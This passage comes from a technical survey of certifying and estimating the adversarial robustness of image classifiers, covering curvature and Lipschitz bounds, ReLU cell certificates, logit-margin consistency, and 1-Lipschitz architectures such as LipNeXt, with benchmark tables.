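The same argument also gives an upper bound. If the perturbation points straight down the gradient, f is at most m − gr + Mr²/2, which reaches zero at

r = (g − √(g² − 2Mm)) / M,

provided that g² is at least 2Mm. Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate, because it proves that a perturbation of about this size changes the label without any search. In the second example it gives exactly 4. In the first, g² is 1 and 2Mm is 12, so it gives no bound.

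Both bounds become easier to interpret as multiples of the linearised distance m/g. Let κ = 2Mm/g². For a single rival, a little algebra shows that

2/(1 + √(1 + κ)) ≤ true distance ÷ linearised distance ≤ 2/(1 + √(1 − κ)),

where the upper bound needs κ ≤ 1. If κ is 0.1, the true distance is within 3% of the estimate. If κ is 1, it can be anywhere from 0.83 to 2 times the estimate. The linearised distance is therefore most reliable for inputs with a small score difference, a steep gradient and little curvature.

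The limit M only has to hold along the paths from the input to the perturbed points, so curvature far from the input doesn't matter. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a local bound of this kind using the Hessian norm in a ball around the input.

More computation can also give a larger radius than the closed formula. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) computes its certificate by convex optimisation, and *Fantastic Four* (2019) gives the derivation. The method adds η times the score difference to half the squared distance from the input, then minimises the sum over all points. For every value of η, this minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. Bounds on the curvature determine which values of η make the sum convex, so that a solver can find its minimum. In the first example, η can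 be as large as 1/2, where the minimum is 1.375 and the certified radius is √(2 × 1.375) = √2.75, the exact distance.

### Bounding the curvature of a whole network

Measuring the Hessian at many points doesn't give a valid M, because the points may miss the place where the curvature is greatest. Entesari and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound from the weights, one layer at a time. They keep track of two numbers for the first k layers: L, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, and C, a limit on how fast the derivatives of that output can change. Suppose the next layer has corresponding limits a and c. In l2, the chain rule then gives

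new C = aC + cL².

The first term is the curvature of the earlier layers, which the new layer can multiply by a factor of a. The second is the curvature of the new layer. It contains L twice because the earlier layers affect both how fast the new layer's input changes and how much the new layer's derivatives contribute to the result.

The calculation starts with L = 1 and C = 0. If each layer has a = 2 and c = 1, L doubles at every layer, and C is 1 after one layer, 6 after two and 28 after three. If a is 1 instead, C is 1, 2 and 3 after the same layers. Entesari and colleagues therefore build some of their networks from layers with a no greater than 1. The curvature limit of such a network is the sum of the limits for its layers.

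For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function, c can be the product of three factors: the fastest rate at which the activation's slope changes, the spectral norm of W, and the largest l2 norm of any row of W. The first factor must be finite, which rules out the ReLU because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. It is finite for tanh, the sigmoid and the exponential linear unit (ELU) with its usual parameter of 1, even though the ELU has no second derivative at zero.

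Entesari and colleagues also tighten the limits by fixing one of the two points they compare at the input x. This works because the derivation of the radius compares gradients elsewhere only with the gradient at x. In their example, the slope of tanh between two arbitrary points can be as large as 1, but between 2 and any other point it is less than 0.582. Fixing one point substantially lowered the average limits on both slope and curvature for fully connected networks on MNIST.

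The tightness of the resulting radii depends on training. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network for low curvature and tested it with l2 perturbations of up to 36/255, or 0.14. The network classified 56.19% of the unperturbed test images correctly. The certificate proved that 47.16% of all test images were both correctly classified and robust, and 48.46% remained correctly classified under projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Robustness at this perturbation size was therefore undecided for only 1.3% of the images.

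The attack certificates were less informative. They covered 808 of the roughly 5,600 correctly classified images, and 645 of those 808 were at sizes up to 36/255. For the other 86%, the computed curvature limit was too large for the upper formula to have a solution. These certificates alone give an upper limit of 49.74% on the share of images that are robust and correctly classified, which is weaker than the limit from the ordinary attack.

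Without special training, the certified radii were too small to be useful. Two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks had zero certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Training with a penalty on the curvature limit raised it to 52.09% for a fully connected network and 49.53% for a convolutional one. The fully connected network lost no accuracy on unperturbed images, but the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 79.95% to 61.15%.

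### A limit on the error close to the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the error by searching along the direction of the gradient instead of calculating the length of the step. Their distance, t, is how far one must move in a straight line down the gradient before the scores tie. In the first example above, t is 3, the same as the linearised distance. In the second, it is 4, the true distance. The search removes the error in the step's length, leaving only the error in its direction.

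They propose two versions for networks with many classes:

- *Closest Boundary* computes a gradient and searches a line for each rival separately, then takes the shortest result.
- *Fast Outer Boundary* compares the predicted class with whichever rival has the highest score at each point. It needs only one gradient and one line search.

In either version, the search can use bisection, as RR-BS does, or Newton's method, whose first step is the linearised distance. Because the line may cross the boundary several times, both methods can miss the first crossing. Brau and colleagues reduce this risk for bisection by trying shorter intervals first.

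When the search has found a crossing, t is an attack distance, so it is at least the boundary distance d. The theorem adds a limit in the other direction for inputs near the boundary. For every factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a width σ such that

d ≤ t ≤ ρd

for every input closer than σ to the boundary. The proof combines two facts about smooth functions. Close to the boundary, the gradient at the input is nearly parallel to the shortest path. A small enough piece of the boundary is also nearly flat, so a line in roughly the right direction must cross it soon. The proof sets the permitted angle and the permitted unevenness together, and this is why ρ does not fall below √2. The actual ratio of t to d approaches 1 as the input approaches a smooth boundary.

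The theorem gives a test for robustness at any ε smaller than σ. If t is less than ε, the input is not robust, and if t is greater than ρε, it is robust. The user does not need to know whether the input lies within σ of the boundary, because an input further away is robust at ε.

The proof assumes that the score difference is infinitely differentiable, has a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary, and is positive outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary within a bounded region. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold in general. They argue that one can satisfy the last assumption by altering the function far from the data, and can regard the network as a quantised version of a smooth function that satisfies the other two.

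Finding σ is harder. The paper proves that σ is at least a constant times the smallest gradient norm divided by the largest Hessian norm, both taken over a region around the boundary where the gradient does not vanish and each input has a unique nearest boundary point. This guaranteed width is largest when ρ = 1.461, where the constant is about 0.13. In the first example, the smallest gradient norm is 1 and the Hessian norm is 2, so the guaranteed width is only 0.07. (The parabola is unbounded, but changing the function far away would fix that.) The origin is about 25 times that far from the boundary, and the ratio of t to d there is 1.81, well above 1.461.

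Brau and colleagues could not compute σ for real networks, so they estimated it from test images as the distance of the closest image for which t is more than ρ times d. They took d to be the length of the shortest perturbation found by three methods: DeepFool, a second attack called Decoupling Direction and Norm, and a penalty method that needed 30,000 to 50,000 network evaluations per image. Closest Boundary needed about 17 evaluations per rival, only one of them with a backward pass. The table gives average l2 distances for images fairly close to the boundary, with bisection as the search method, and the estimated σ for Closest Boundary at ρ = 1.461.

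| Images | Shortest found | Closest Boundary | Fast Outer Boundary | DeepFool | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.172 | 1.467 | 1.645 | 1.526 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.255 | 0.385 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs | 1.204 | 1.667 | 2.221 | 1.516 | 0.58 |

On average, Closest Boundary overestimated the shortest known distance by 25% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, while DeepFool overestimated it by 22% to 30% across the four sets. Closest Boundary was more accurate for images near the boundary, as the theorem predicts, but only 715 to 970 images per set were near enough, that is, within the estimated σ. This is roughly 11% to 16% of the number in the distance comparison.

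The estimated σ also depended on the search method. With Newton's method, the estimate for Closest Boundary fell from 0.08 to 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.00 on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues say this is because Newton's method sometimes finds a later crossing.

An estimate of σ from test images is unproven, because another image may violate the bound at a shorter distance. Brau and colleagues calculated σ from a random 60% of the test images and then checked t/1.461 as a lower bound for images within that distance. The bound exceeded the shortest known perturbation for 0.12% to 0.54% of these images, or one to four images per set. They also ran four attacks limited to perturbations of size t/1.461. None succeeded on MNIST or traffic-sign images within the estimated σ. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on one such image in each set according to the paper's text,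 but on three and five according to a caption. The method therefore estimates the distance well near the boundary, but it certifies robustness only if σ is proven.

### ReLU networks

Inside one linear cell of a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero. Setting M = 0 in the curvature argument makes the linearised distance a certified radius, but only as far as the edge of the cell, where the gradient jumps. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth function that bends over a very short interval doesn't help much, because M grows as the interval shrinks, and for large M the certified radius shrinks towards zero like √(2m/M). The guaranteed width in Brau and colleagues' theorem shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/M.

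A different certificate uses the cell directly. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) shows that each cell is a polyhedron described by one linear inequality per hidden unit, which holds as long as the unit's input keeps its sign. Within the cell, a unit's input is a linear function of the network's input, so the distance to the corresponding edge is the size of the unit's input divided by the norm of its gradient, as for a score difference.

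The simplex certificate is the smaller of the linearised distance and the distance to the nearest edge of the cell. No label-changing point can be closer than this, because any such point inside the cell is at least as far away as the linearised distance, and any point outside is beyond an edge. The certificate is exact when the linearised distance is smaller, but when the edge is nearer, it proves robustness only up to the edge.

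Two networks can have the same linearised distance and the same certificate even though their true distances differ by a factor of three. Suppose the score difference is 3 − x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) in the first network and 3 − x₁ + ½·ReLU(x₁ − 1) in the second. At the origin, both have a linearised distance of 3, and the edge of the cell is at distance 1, so both have a certificate of 1. Beyond the edge, the first score difference falls three times as fast as before and reaches zero at 1.67, while the second falls half as fast as before and reaches zero at 5.

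In large networks the nearest edge is likely to be very close, because the certificate takes the minimum distance over all hidden units. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units has 3,072 inequalities, and a single unit with an input close to zero can be enough to bring the nearest edge close. As a rough example, if the distances to these edges were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the smallest would average about 0.003. Real distances are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, but adding units without changing the existing ones cannot increase the minimum.

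Singla and Feizi tested the certificate on MNIST with a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The certificate was always smaller than the distance found by DeepFool, as a lower bound should be. On some images the two were close, so the cell was large enough to be informative in those cases. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 units, the certificate took 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 13 to 21 seconds for three other certified bounds, although those times came from other papers and possibly different hardware.

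The linearised distance can be accurate even when the input is near the edge of its cell, although a nearby edge limits what can be certified. The scores are continuous across the edge, and when one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes only by that unit's contribution. If these changes are small or largely cancel on the way to the decision boundary, the estimate can remain accurate across many cells. If they add up, the estimate can be far too large or too small, and neither error can be detected from the gradient at the input.

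## When is the gap between the top two scores enough on its own?

The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, so it is available with every prediction and requires no gradient computation. It can't give the distance to the decision boundary, but it can still rank inputs correctly by that distance, for example when the margin shrinks at about the same rate on the way to the boundary for every input. In 2024, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the ranking was mostly right for 30 of the 32 adversarially trained networks in their main experiment.

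### A distance in the last feature layer

Most classifiers work in two stages. A feature extractor turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), called features, and the last layer computes each logit as a linear function of them:

z_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

where w_k is the list of weights for class k and b_k is a constant. Because the logits are linear in the features, the distance formula for linear classifiers is exact in the space of features. The distance from h(x) to the boundary between the predicted class c and a rival k is

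[z_c(x) − z_k(x)] / ‖w_c − w_k‖′.

The denominator depends only on the trained weights and the two classes. If the weights of every pair of classes are the same distance C apart, then the nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up class, and its distance from the input is the logit margin divided by C.

Without equal spacing, the nearest boundary in feature space may belong to a class other than the runner-up, as it can in input space.

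Ngnawé and colleagues checked how much this matters by replacing the margin with the exact feature distance on 26 networks. The rank correlation τ with the boundary distance, as estimated by an attack, rose by at most 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and changed by at most 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The false-positive rate at 95% detection fell by at most five percentage points, from 31% to 26%. They call the effect negligible and prefer the margin, because searching over all rival classes takes longer when there are many. With ten classes, the exact distance needs only nine divisions, so there is little reason not to use it.

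### From feature distance to input distance

The feature distance doesn't show how much the image itself has to change. For that, one needs to know how fast the margin shrinks as the image moves towards the boundary. Write m(x) for the margin at the input and d(x) for the boundary distance. The margin is zero at the nearest boundary point, so the average rate at which it falls on the straight path there is

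s(x) = m(x) / d(x), and therefore m(x) = s(x) d(x).

If s were the same for all inputs, the margin would be proportional to the distance, and both would rank the inputs identically. For a classifier with linear logits, s(x) is the dual norm of the gradient, which is the denominator of the linearised distance. If the gradient norm hardly varies between inputs, dividing by it leaves the order almost unchanged, so the backward pass adds little to the ranking.

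Suppose two images are at distances of 4 and 6, in units of 1/255. If their margins fall at rates of 0.5 and 0.4 per unit, the margins are 2 and 2.4, which puts the images in the right order. If the rate for the further image is only 0.3, its margin is 1.8 and the order is wrong. The margin always orders a pair correctly when the ratio of the distances is larger than the ratio of the rates. If the rates differ by at most 25% across all inputs, the margin correctly orders any two inputs whose distances differ by more than 25%. Rates that rise with distance do no harm, because they spread the margins further apart.

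### Margin consistency and the proof

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂).

By their theorem, this holds exactly when, for every ε, some cut-off λ on the margin makes no errors. They prove it for finite sets of inputs, which avoids complications with infinite ones.

Suppose the network is margin-consistent, and choose any ε.

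1. Collect the non-robust inputs, those with d(x) ≤ ε. Let x₀ be the one furthest from the boundary, and set λ = m(x₀).
2. Every non-robust input is at most as far from the boundary as x₀, so its margin is at most λ.
3. Every robust input is further from the boundary than x₀, so its margin is greater than λ.

The cut-off λ therefore makes no errors. If the set contains no non-robust inputs, λ = 0 works, because every margin is positive.

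For the converse, suppose ranking by margin puts two inputs in the wrong order, so that x₁ is further from the boundary than x₂ but its margin is no larger. At ε = d(x₂), x₂ is non-robust and x₁ is robust. Any cut-off high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁, so no cut-off separates them at this ε.

This argument does not cover two inputs at the same distance with different margins. They violate the definition, but no ε requires a cut-off to separate them. The converse therefore holds only if no two inputs are at the same distance, or if the definition is weakened slightly to require only that an input further from the boundary has a larger margin.

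The theorem concerns perfect order, which no network in the study achieved. Experiments are needed to measure how well a cut-off works when the order is only mostly right.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 13 CIFAR-100 networks, trained with methods published between 2018 and 2023. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and they trained five themselves. The set includes convolutional networks of several sizes and a few transformers. The reference distances come from the unrestricted FAB runs on the 10,000 test images. An appendix adds ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness and five ImageNet networks tested on 1,000 images.

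| Networks | ε | τ | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 17 networks | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, Ding and colleagues' network | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, Xu and colleagues' network | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 13 networks | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
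| CIFAR-10, l2, 10 networks | 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 5 networks | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.82 means the margin correctly orders 91% of image pairs, and a τ of 0.28 means it correctly orders 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even on the better networks, the detector raises many false alarms. Suppose half of 10,000 images are robust. A detector that catches 95% of the non-robust images with a false-positive rate of 13% would miss 250 non-robust images and flag 650 robust ones. With a false-positive rate of 33%, it would flag 1,650 robust images. This may be acceptable for choosing which images to examine more closely, but it would cause many unnecessary stops if every alarm stopped an automated system.

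A network's τ also doesn't determine how well its margin detects non-robust inputs at a particular ε. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had a τ of 0.74, but their false-positive rates were 31% and 18%. τ counts every pair of images equally, whereas detection at 8/255 depends only on pairs with one image on each side of that distance. For networks with high margin consistency, detection also worked well at other values of ε. Below 2/255 and above 16/255, the numbers of robust and non-robust images became too unequal for a useful comparison.

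All the reference distances come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true distances, and the study certified none of the images as robust. If FAB overestimated the distances at random, the noise would tend to lower τ, but if it overestimated them mainly for images with large margins, τ would be too high. The results therefore show how well the margin predicts FAB's distances, and its agreement with the true distances depends on how close FAB's distances are to them. Ngnawé and colleagues say that the margin provides no certificate, and suggest using it to choose which images to send to a verifier or a more thorough attack.

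### Cut-offs differ between networks

The same margin can indicate robustness in one network and fragility in another. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off that caught 95% of the non-robust images at 8/255 ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across networks. An image with a margin of 3 would pass as robust in the network with the lowest cut-off but be flagged as non-robust in the one with the highest. A detector based on the margin therefore needs a new cut-off for each network and after each retraining.

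Adversarial training can also change how a network ranks images by confidence. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared how an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one rank the images within each CIFAR-10 class by softmax value. On average, 11.8% of the images differed in rank by more than half the maximum difference. An ordinary network's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which images are fragile for an adversarially trained one.

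Ngnawé and colleagues also looked at the margins of the adversarial examples that FAB found. For every network they list, 99% of these examples had margins below the detection cut-off, usually far below it. In the network with a cut-off of 11.04, the 99th percentile was 0.06. This is mostly because FAB searches for the smallest perturbation and so ends up next to the boundary.

An attacker can also push an input well past the boundary. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked images using projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255, then tried to tell them from clean images by their highest softmax probability. The AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis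 with Certification* (2026) argues that if the scores can change only slowly, an attack with a limited budget can give an input only a small margin. When the scores change steeply, this limit on the margin is too loose to help.

### The two exceptions and the learned pseudo-margin

The margin did poorly on two CIFAR-10 networks, from Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023). Both groups used training methods that directly enlarge the boundary distance. That may be part of the reason, but two networks are too few to establish it, and the margin had a τ of 0.66 on the l2 version of Ding and colleagues' network.

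Unequal spacing of the class weights explains little of the problem. Using the exact feature distance raised τ only from 0.28 to 0.32 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for Xu and colleagues'. Most of the problem must therefore come from how the feature extractor maps images to features.

Across all the networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy, so high robust accuracy does not rule out a weak correlation either. Xu and colleagues' network had a weak correlation but the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, at 63.9%, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19.0% had a τ of 0.83.

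For these two networks, they trained a small additional network to predict the boundary distance from the features. It has five layers of 512 units, and its output is called a pseudo-margin. They measured attack distances for 5,000 training images, held back 1,000 of them for validation, and minimised the squared error of the predictions.

| Network | Score | τ | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
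|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The margin evidently discards some of the information that the features contain about the distance. But the pseudo-margin performs worse than the plain margin on most of the other networks, and for Ding and colleagues' network it flags half of the robust images. It also learns from attack distances, so any systematic error in the attack carries over to its predictions.

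### Why the order might be right

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the feature extractors of margin-consistent networks behave locally like isometries, which are maps that preserve distances up to a constant factor. If

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

for an input x and nearby points x′, the closest boundary point in input space corresponds to the closest boundary point in feature space. With equally spaced class weights, the boundary distance is then κ/C times the logit margin. The order is right if κ is the same for all inputs.

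A feature layer with fewer dimensions than the image can't preserve distances in every direction, so the hypothesis requires it to preserve them only in directions that lead straight to the boundary. To test this, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features and those of its closest known adversarial example. This feature distance correlated with both the attack distance in input space and the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they don't require an isometry. A feature extractor that stretched long distances more than short ones would also produce them, and would still keep the distances in the same order.

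Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant is not enough to make it margin-consistent. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, then an input at distance d(x) from the boundary has a margin m(x) ≤ L d(x), because the margin is zero at the boundary. This sets a maximum for the margin at each distance but no useful minimum. With L = 1, an input at distance 1 may have a margin of 0.9 while another at distance 2 has a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the input closer to the boundary has the larger margin.

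Very long training could also destroy margin consistency. When training continues after a network fits all its training data, the features of each class tend to move towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same margin, so the margin could not rank them. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the collapse is incomplete in practice, and that the remaining differences between features carry the information about distance. They did not test how margin consistency changes as training continues.

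### Estimating robust accuracy from a few hundred attacks

Measuring robust accuracy normally means attacking every test image. Ngnawé and colleagues propose attacking only a random subset and using the margin for the rest:

1. Estimate the boundary distances of the images in the subset with an attack.
2. Try several cut-offs on the margin, each of which flags at least 80% of the subset's non-robust images. Keep the one that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy.
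3. Count the images in the whole test set that the network classifies correctly with a margin above the cut-off.

Individual errors matter less in estimating robust accuracy than in detection, since false alarms and missed images can cancel out in the total. With 500 attacked images, the estimates were close to the published robust accuracies for the strongly margin-consistent networks, but not for the two exceptions. In most cases, 300 images were enough to bring the average error below 2 percentage points.

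The saving looks smaller next to a simpler method. If a network's robust accuracy is 50%, attacking 300 random images and reporting the share that survives gives an average error of about 2.3 points, without using the margin. The margin is more useful for images that no one has attacked. For example, it can estimate the share of non-robust inputs in a large unlabelled collection or show which classes are more fragile. Ngnawé and colleagues examined a strongly margin-consistent network and a weakly consistent one class by class. In the first, classes that differed in distance to the decision boundary also differed in margin. In the second, the correlation between margin and distance varied considerably between classes, so the margin was not a fair basis for comparing them.

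### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use the margin but do not repeat the comparison with attack distances, so the evidence for margin consistency still comes mainly from the original study. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours and reports a τ of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These values measure agreement between feature space and logit space, so they don't show whether either one follows distance in image space.

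In adversarial training, the margin can help choose which examples to perturb. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes one version, the true-class logit minus the largest other logit, as a common measure for this purpose. This version is negative for misclassified images and needs the true label, which a deployed system doesn't have.

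*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) divides the margin over a fixed rival class by the largest drop in that margin that the gradient at the input predicts within the perturbation budget. This removes the arbitrary scale of the logits. When the budget is an lp ball of radius ε, the predicted drop is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so the quotient is the linearised distance to the boundary with that class, divided by ε. The method adds two quantities on the same scale. One measures the shortfall of a single attack step, and the other, called drift, measures the change as the attack takes more steps. The clean margin does not show drift, but median drift consistently ranked networks by how much their measured robustness fell under longer attacks.

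For mild image changes, Kalita and Singh derive a rule that uses only the clean margin and comes with a statistical guarantee. If the predicted class's logit falls by a and a rival's rises by b, the rival can overtake it only if a + b is at least the margin. Since a + b is at most √2 times √(a² + b²), the label can change only if the margin is at most √2 times the l2 size of the change in all the logits. With a margin of 2, for example, the label can't change if the l2 size of that change is less than 1.41.

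One method applies six mild changes, such as a small rotation, blur or JPEG compression, to a set of calibration images, which need no labels. For each image, it records √2 times the largest logit change. With 999 images and an error level of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest of these values, and a new image passes if its margin exceeds the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that it passes and one of the six changes flips its predicted label is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 test runs.

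The 5% is a share of all images, including those that do not pass. If only a fifth of the images pass, as many as a quarter of those could flip without violating the guarantee. The rule also covers only the six changes used in calibration, so it gives no lower bound on the boundary distance, which depends on the worst perturbation of a given size.

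## Can a limit on how fast the scores change turn the gap into a guarantee?

If the logit margin can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the input must move at least margin/L before the margin reaches zero, so margin/L is a certified radius. L is hard to find. A limit that holds for the whole input space is often so large that the radius is too small to be useful, and the exact limit near one input takes too long to compute. Some researchers build networks whose L is known in advance. Others estimate L from random samples, so the radius is no longer guaranteed.

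### The bound

Let f be the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, with value m at the input x. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ for every perturbation δ, and so

f(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than m/L, so the rival class's score stays below the predicted class's score within that distance. With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest m/L among them.

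For a differentiable function, L is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends this to ReLU networks by using directional derivatives where the gradient jumps. The bound is therefore the linearised distance with the gradient norm at the input replaced by the largest in the region, so it can never exceed the linearised distance.

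If the limit L holds only within a distance R of the input, the certified radius is the smaller of m/L and R. Take the earlier example f = 3 − x₁ − x₂², with the input at the origin and a true l2 distance of 1.66. The norm of its gradient, √(1 + 4x₂²), is unbounded, so f has no global Lipschitz constant. Within a distance R of the origin, L is √(1 + 4R²). For R = 1, m/L is 1.34 and the certified radius is 1. For R = 5, L is about 10 and the certified radius is only 0.30. The best choice is R = 1.17, which certifies a radius of 1.17, compared with 1.30 from the curvature bound.

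### Where the √2 comes from

The known limit often applies to the whole vector of logits rather than to the difference between two of them. The inequality behind Kalita and Singh's rule implies that the label can change only if the logits change by at least m/√2 in l2 norm. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the leading logit by m/2 and raises its rival by m/2. If a perturbation of l2 norm r changes the logits by at most Lr in l2 norm, the certified radius is therefore m/(√2 L).

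*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifying networks this way, gives the factor for any lp norm as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 1 in l1, √2 in l2 and 2 in l-infinity. In l-infinity both logits can move by the full Lr at once, so the gap can shrink by 2Lr.

Limiting only the feature extractor can work at least as well. If the features never move further than the input in l2 distance, then the exact distance to the boundary in feature space (the score difference divided by ‖w_c − w_k‖) is a certified radius. The label cannot change until the features have moved that far, which requires the input to move at least as far.

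### Global and local constants

A global constant is easy to bound because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. In l2, the constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix W is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. An evaluator computes the product once, and each certificate then takes a single forward pass.

The product is usually far too large, because it is accurate only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies two entries by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius is then 100 times smaller than it needs to be.

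Dividing all the margins by the same global constant also leaves their order unchanged, so the constant can add a guarantee to the logit margin but cannot improve the ranking.

Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no global Lipschitz constant. They multiply together quantities computed from the input, and a product such as u · v changes faster when u and v are larger. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes replacements that have a finite constant, such as attention with scores based on squared distances, but the bound for the squared-distance version worsens as the input sequence gets longer.

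A local Lipschitz constant leaves out steep parts of the function far from the input, so it allows a larger radius. For a ReLU network, its exact value is the largest gradient norm among all the linear cells that the region touches. A network with one hidden layer, only five inputs and 100 hidden units can have about 79 million cells, by Weng and colleagues' count.

Approximating the local Lipschitz constant doesn't remove the difficulty, because the hardness result for approximating the l1 distance also covers methods that divide a margin by a bound on that constant. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a closed formula for networks with one hidden layer in 2017, but Weng and colleagues say such a formula is hard to derive for deeper networks.

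### Networks built to have a constant of 1

A tighter bound on L doesn't move the decision boundary, so it can't make a fragile network more robust. Researchers therefore train networks to produce large margins with L fixed at 1. Fixing L also removes the arbitrary scale of the logits.

Keeping every layer's spectral norm at or below 1 is enough for the guarantee, but the certificate can still be loose. If one layer multiplies two entries by 1 and 0.1, and the next by 0.1 and 1, the product bound is 1 while the two layers together shrink every change tenfold. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. They have three main ways to obtain them:

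- *Penalty.* The training loss includes a term that grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but not all the way. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the product is 1.37, and a certificate that assumed 1 would be wrong.
- *Parameterisation.* A formula turns unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is a rotation, whatever the value of θ.
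- *Manifold optimisation.* The optimiser moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices, by multiplying the current matrix by a small rotation at each step.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses manifold optimisation to train networks with up to two billion parameters. It approximates each small rotation with the first few terms of a series, and restores orthogonality once per pass through the training data. It also drops convolutions, the layers that usually combine neighbouring pixels. A single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so all it can do is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

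The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2025. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified l2 radius of at least the given size. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Images | Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
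| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million, extra generated training images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
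| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

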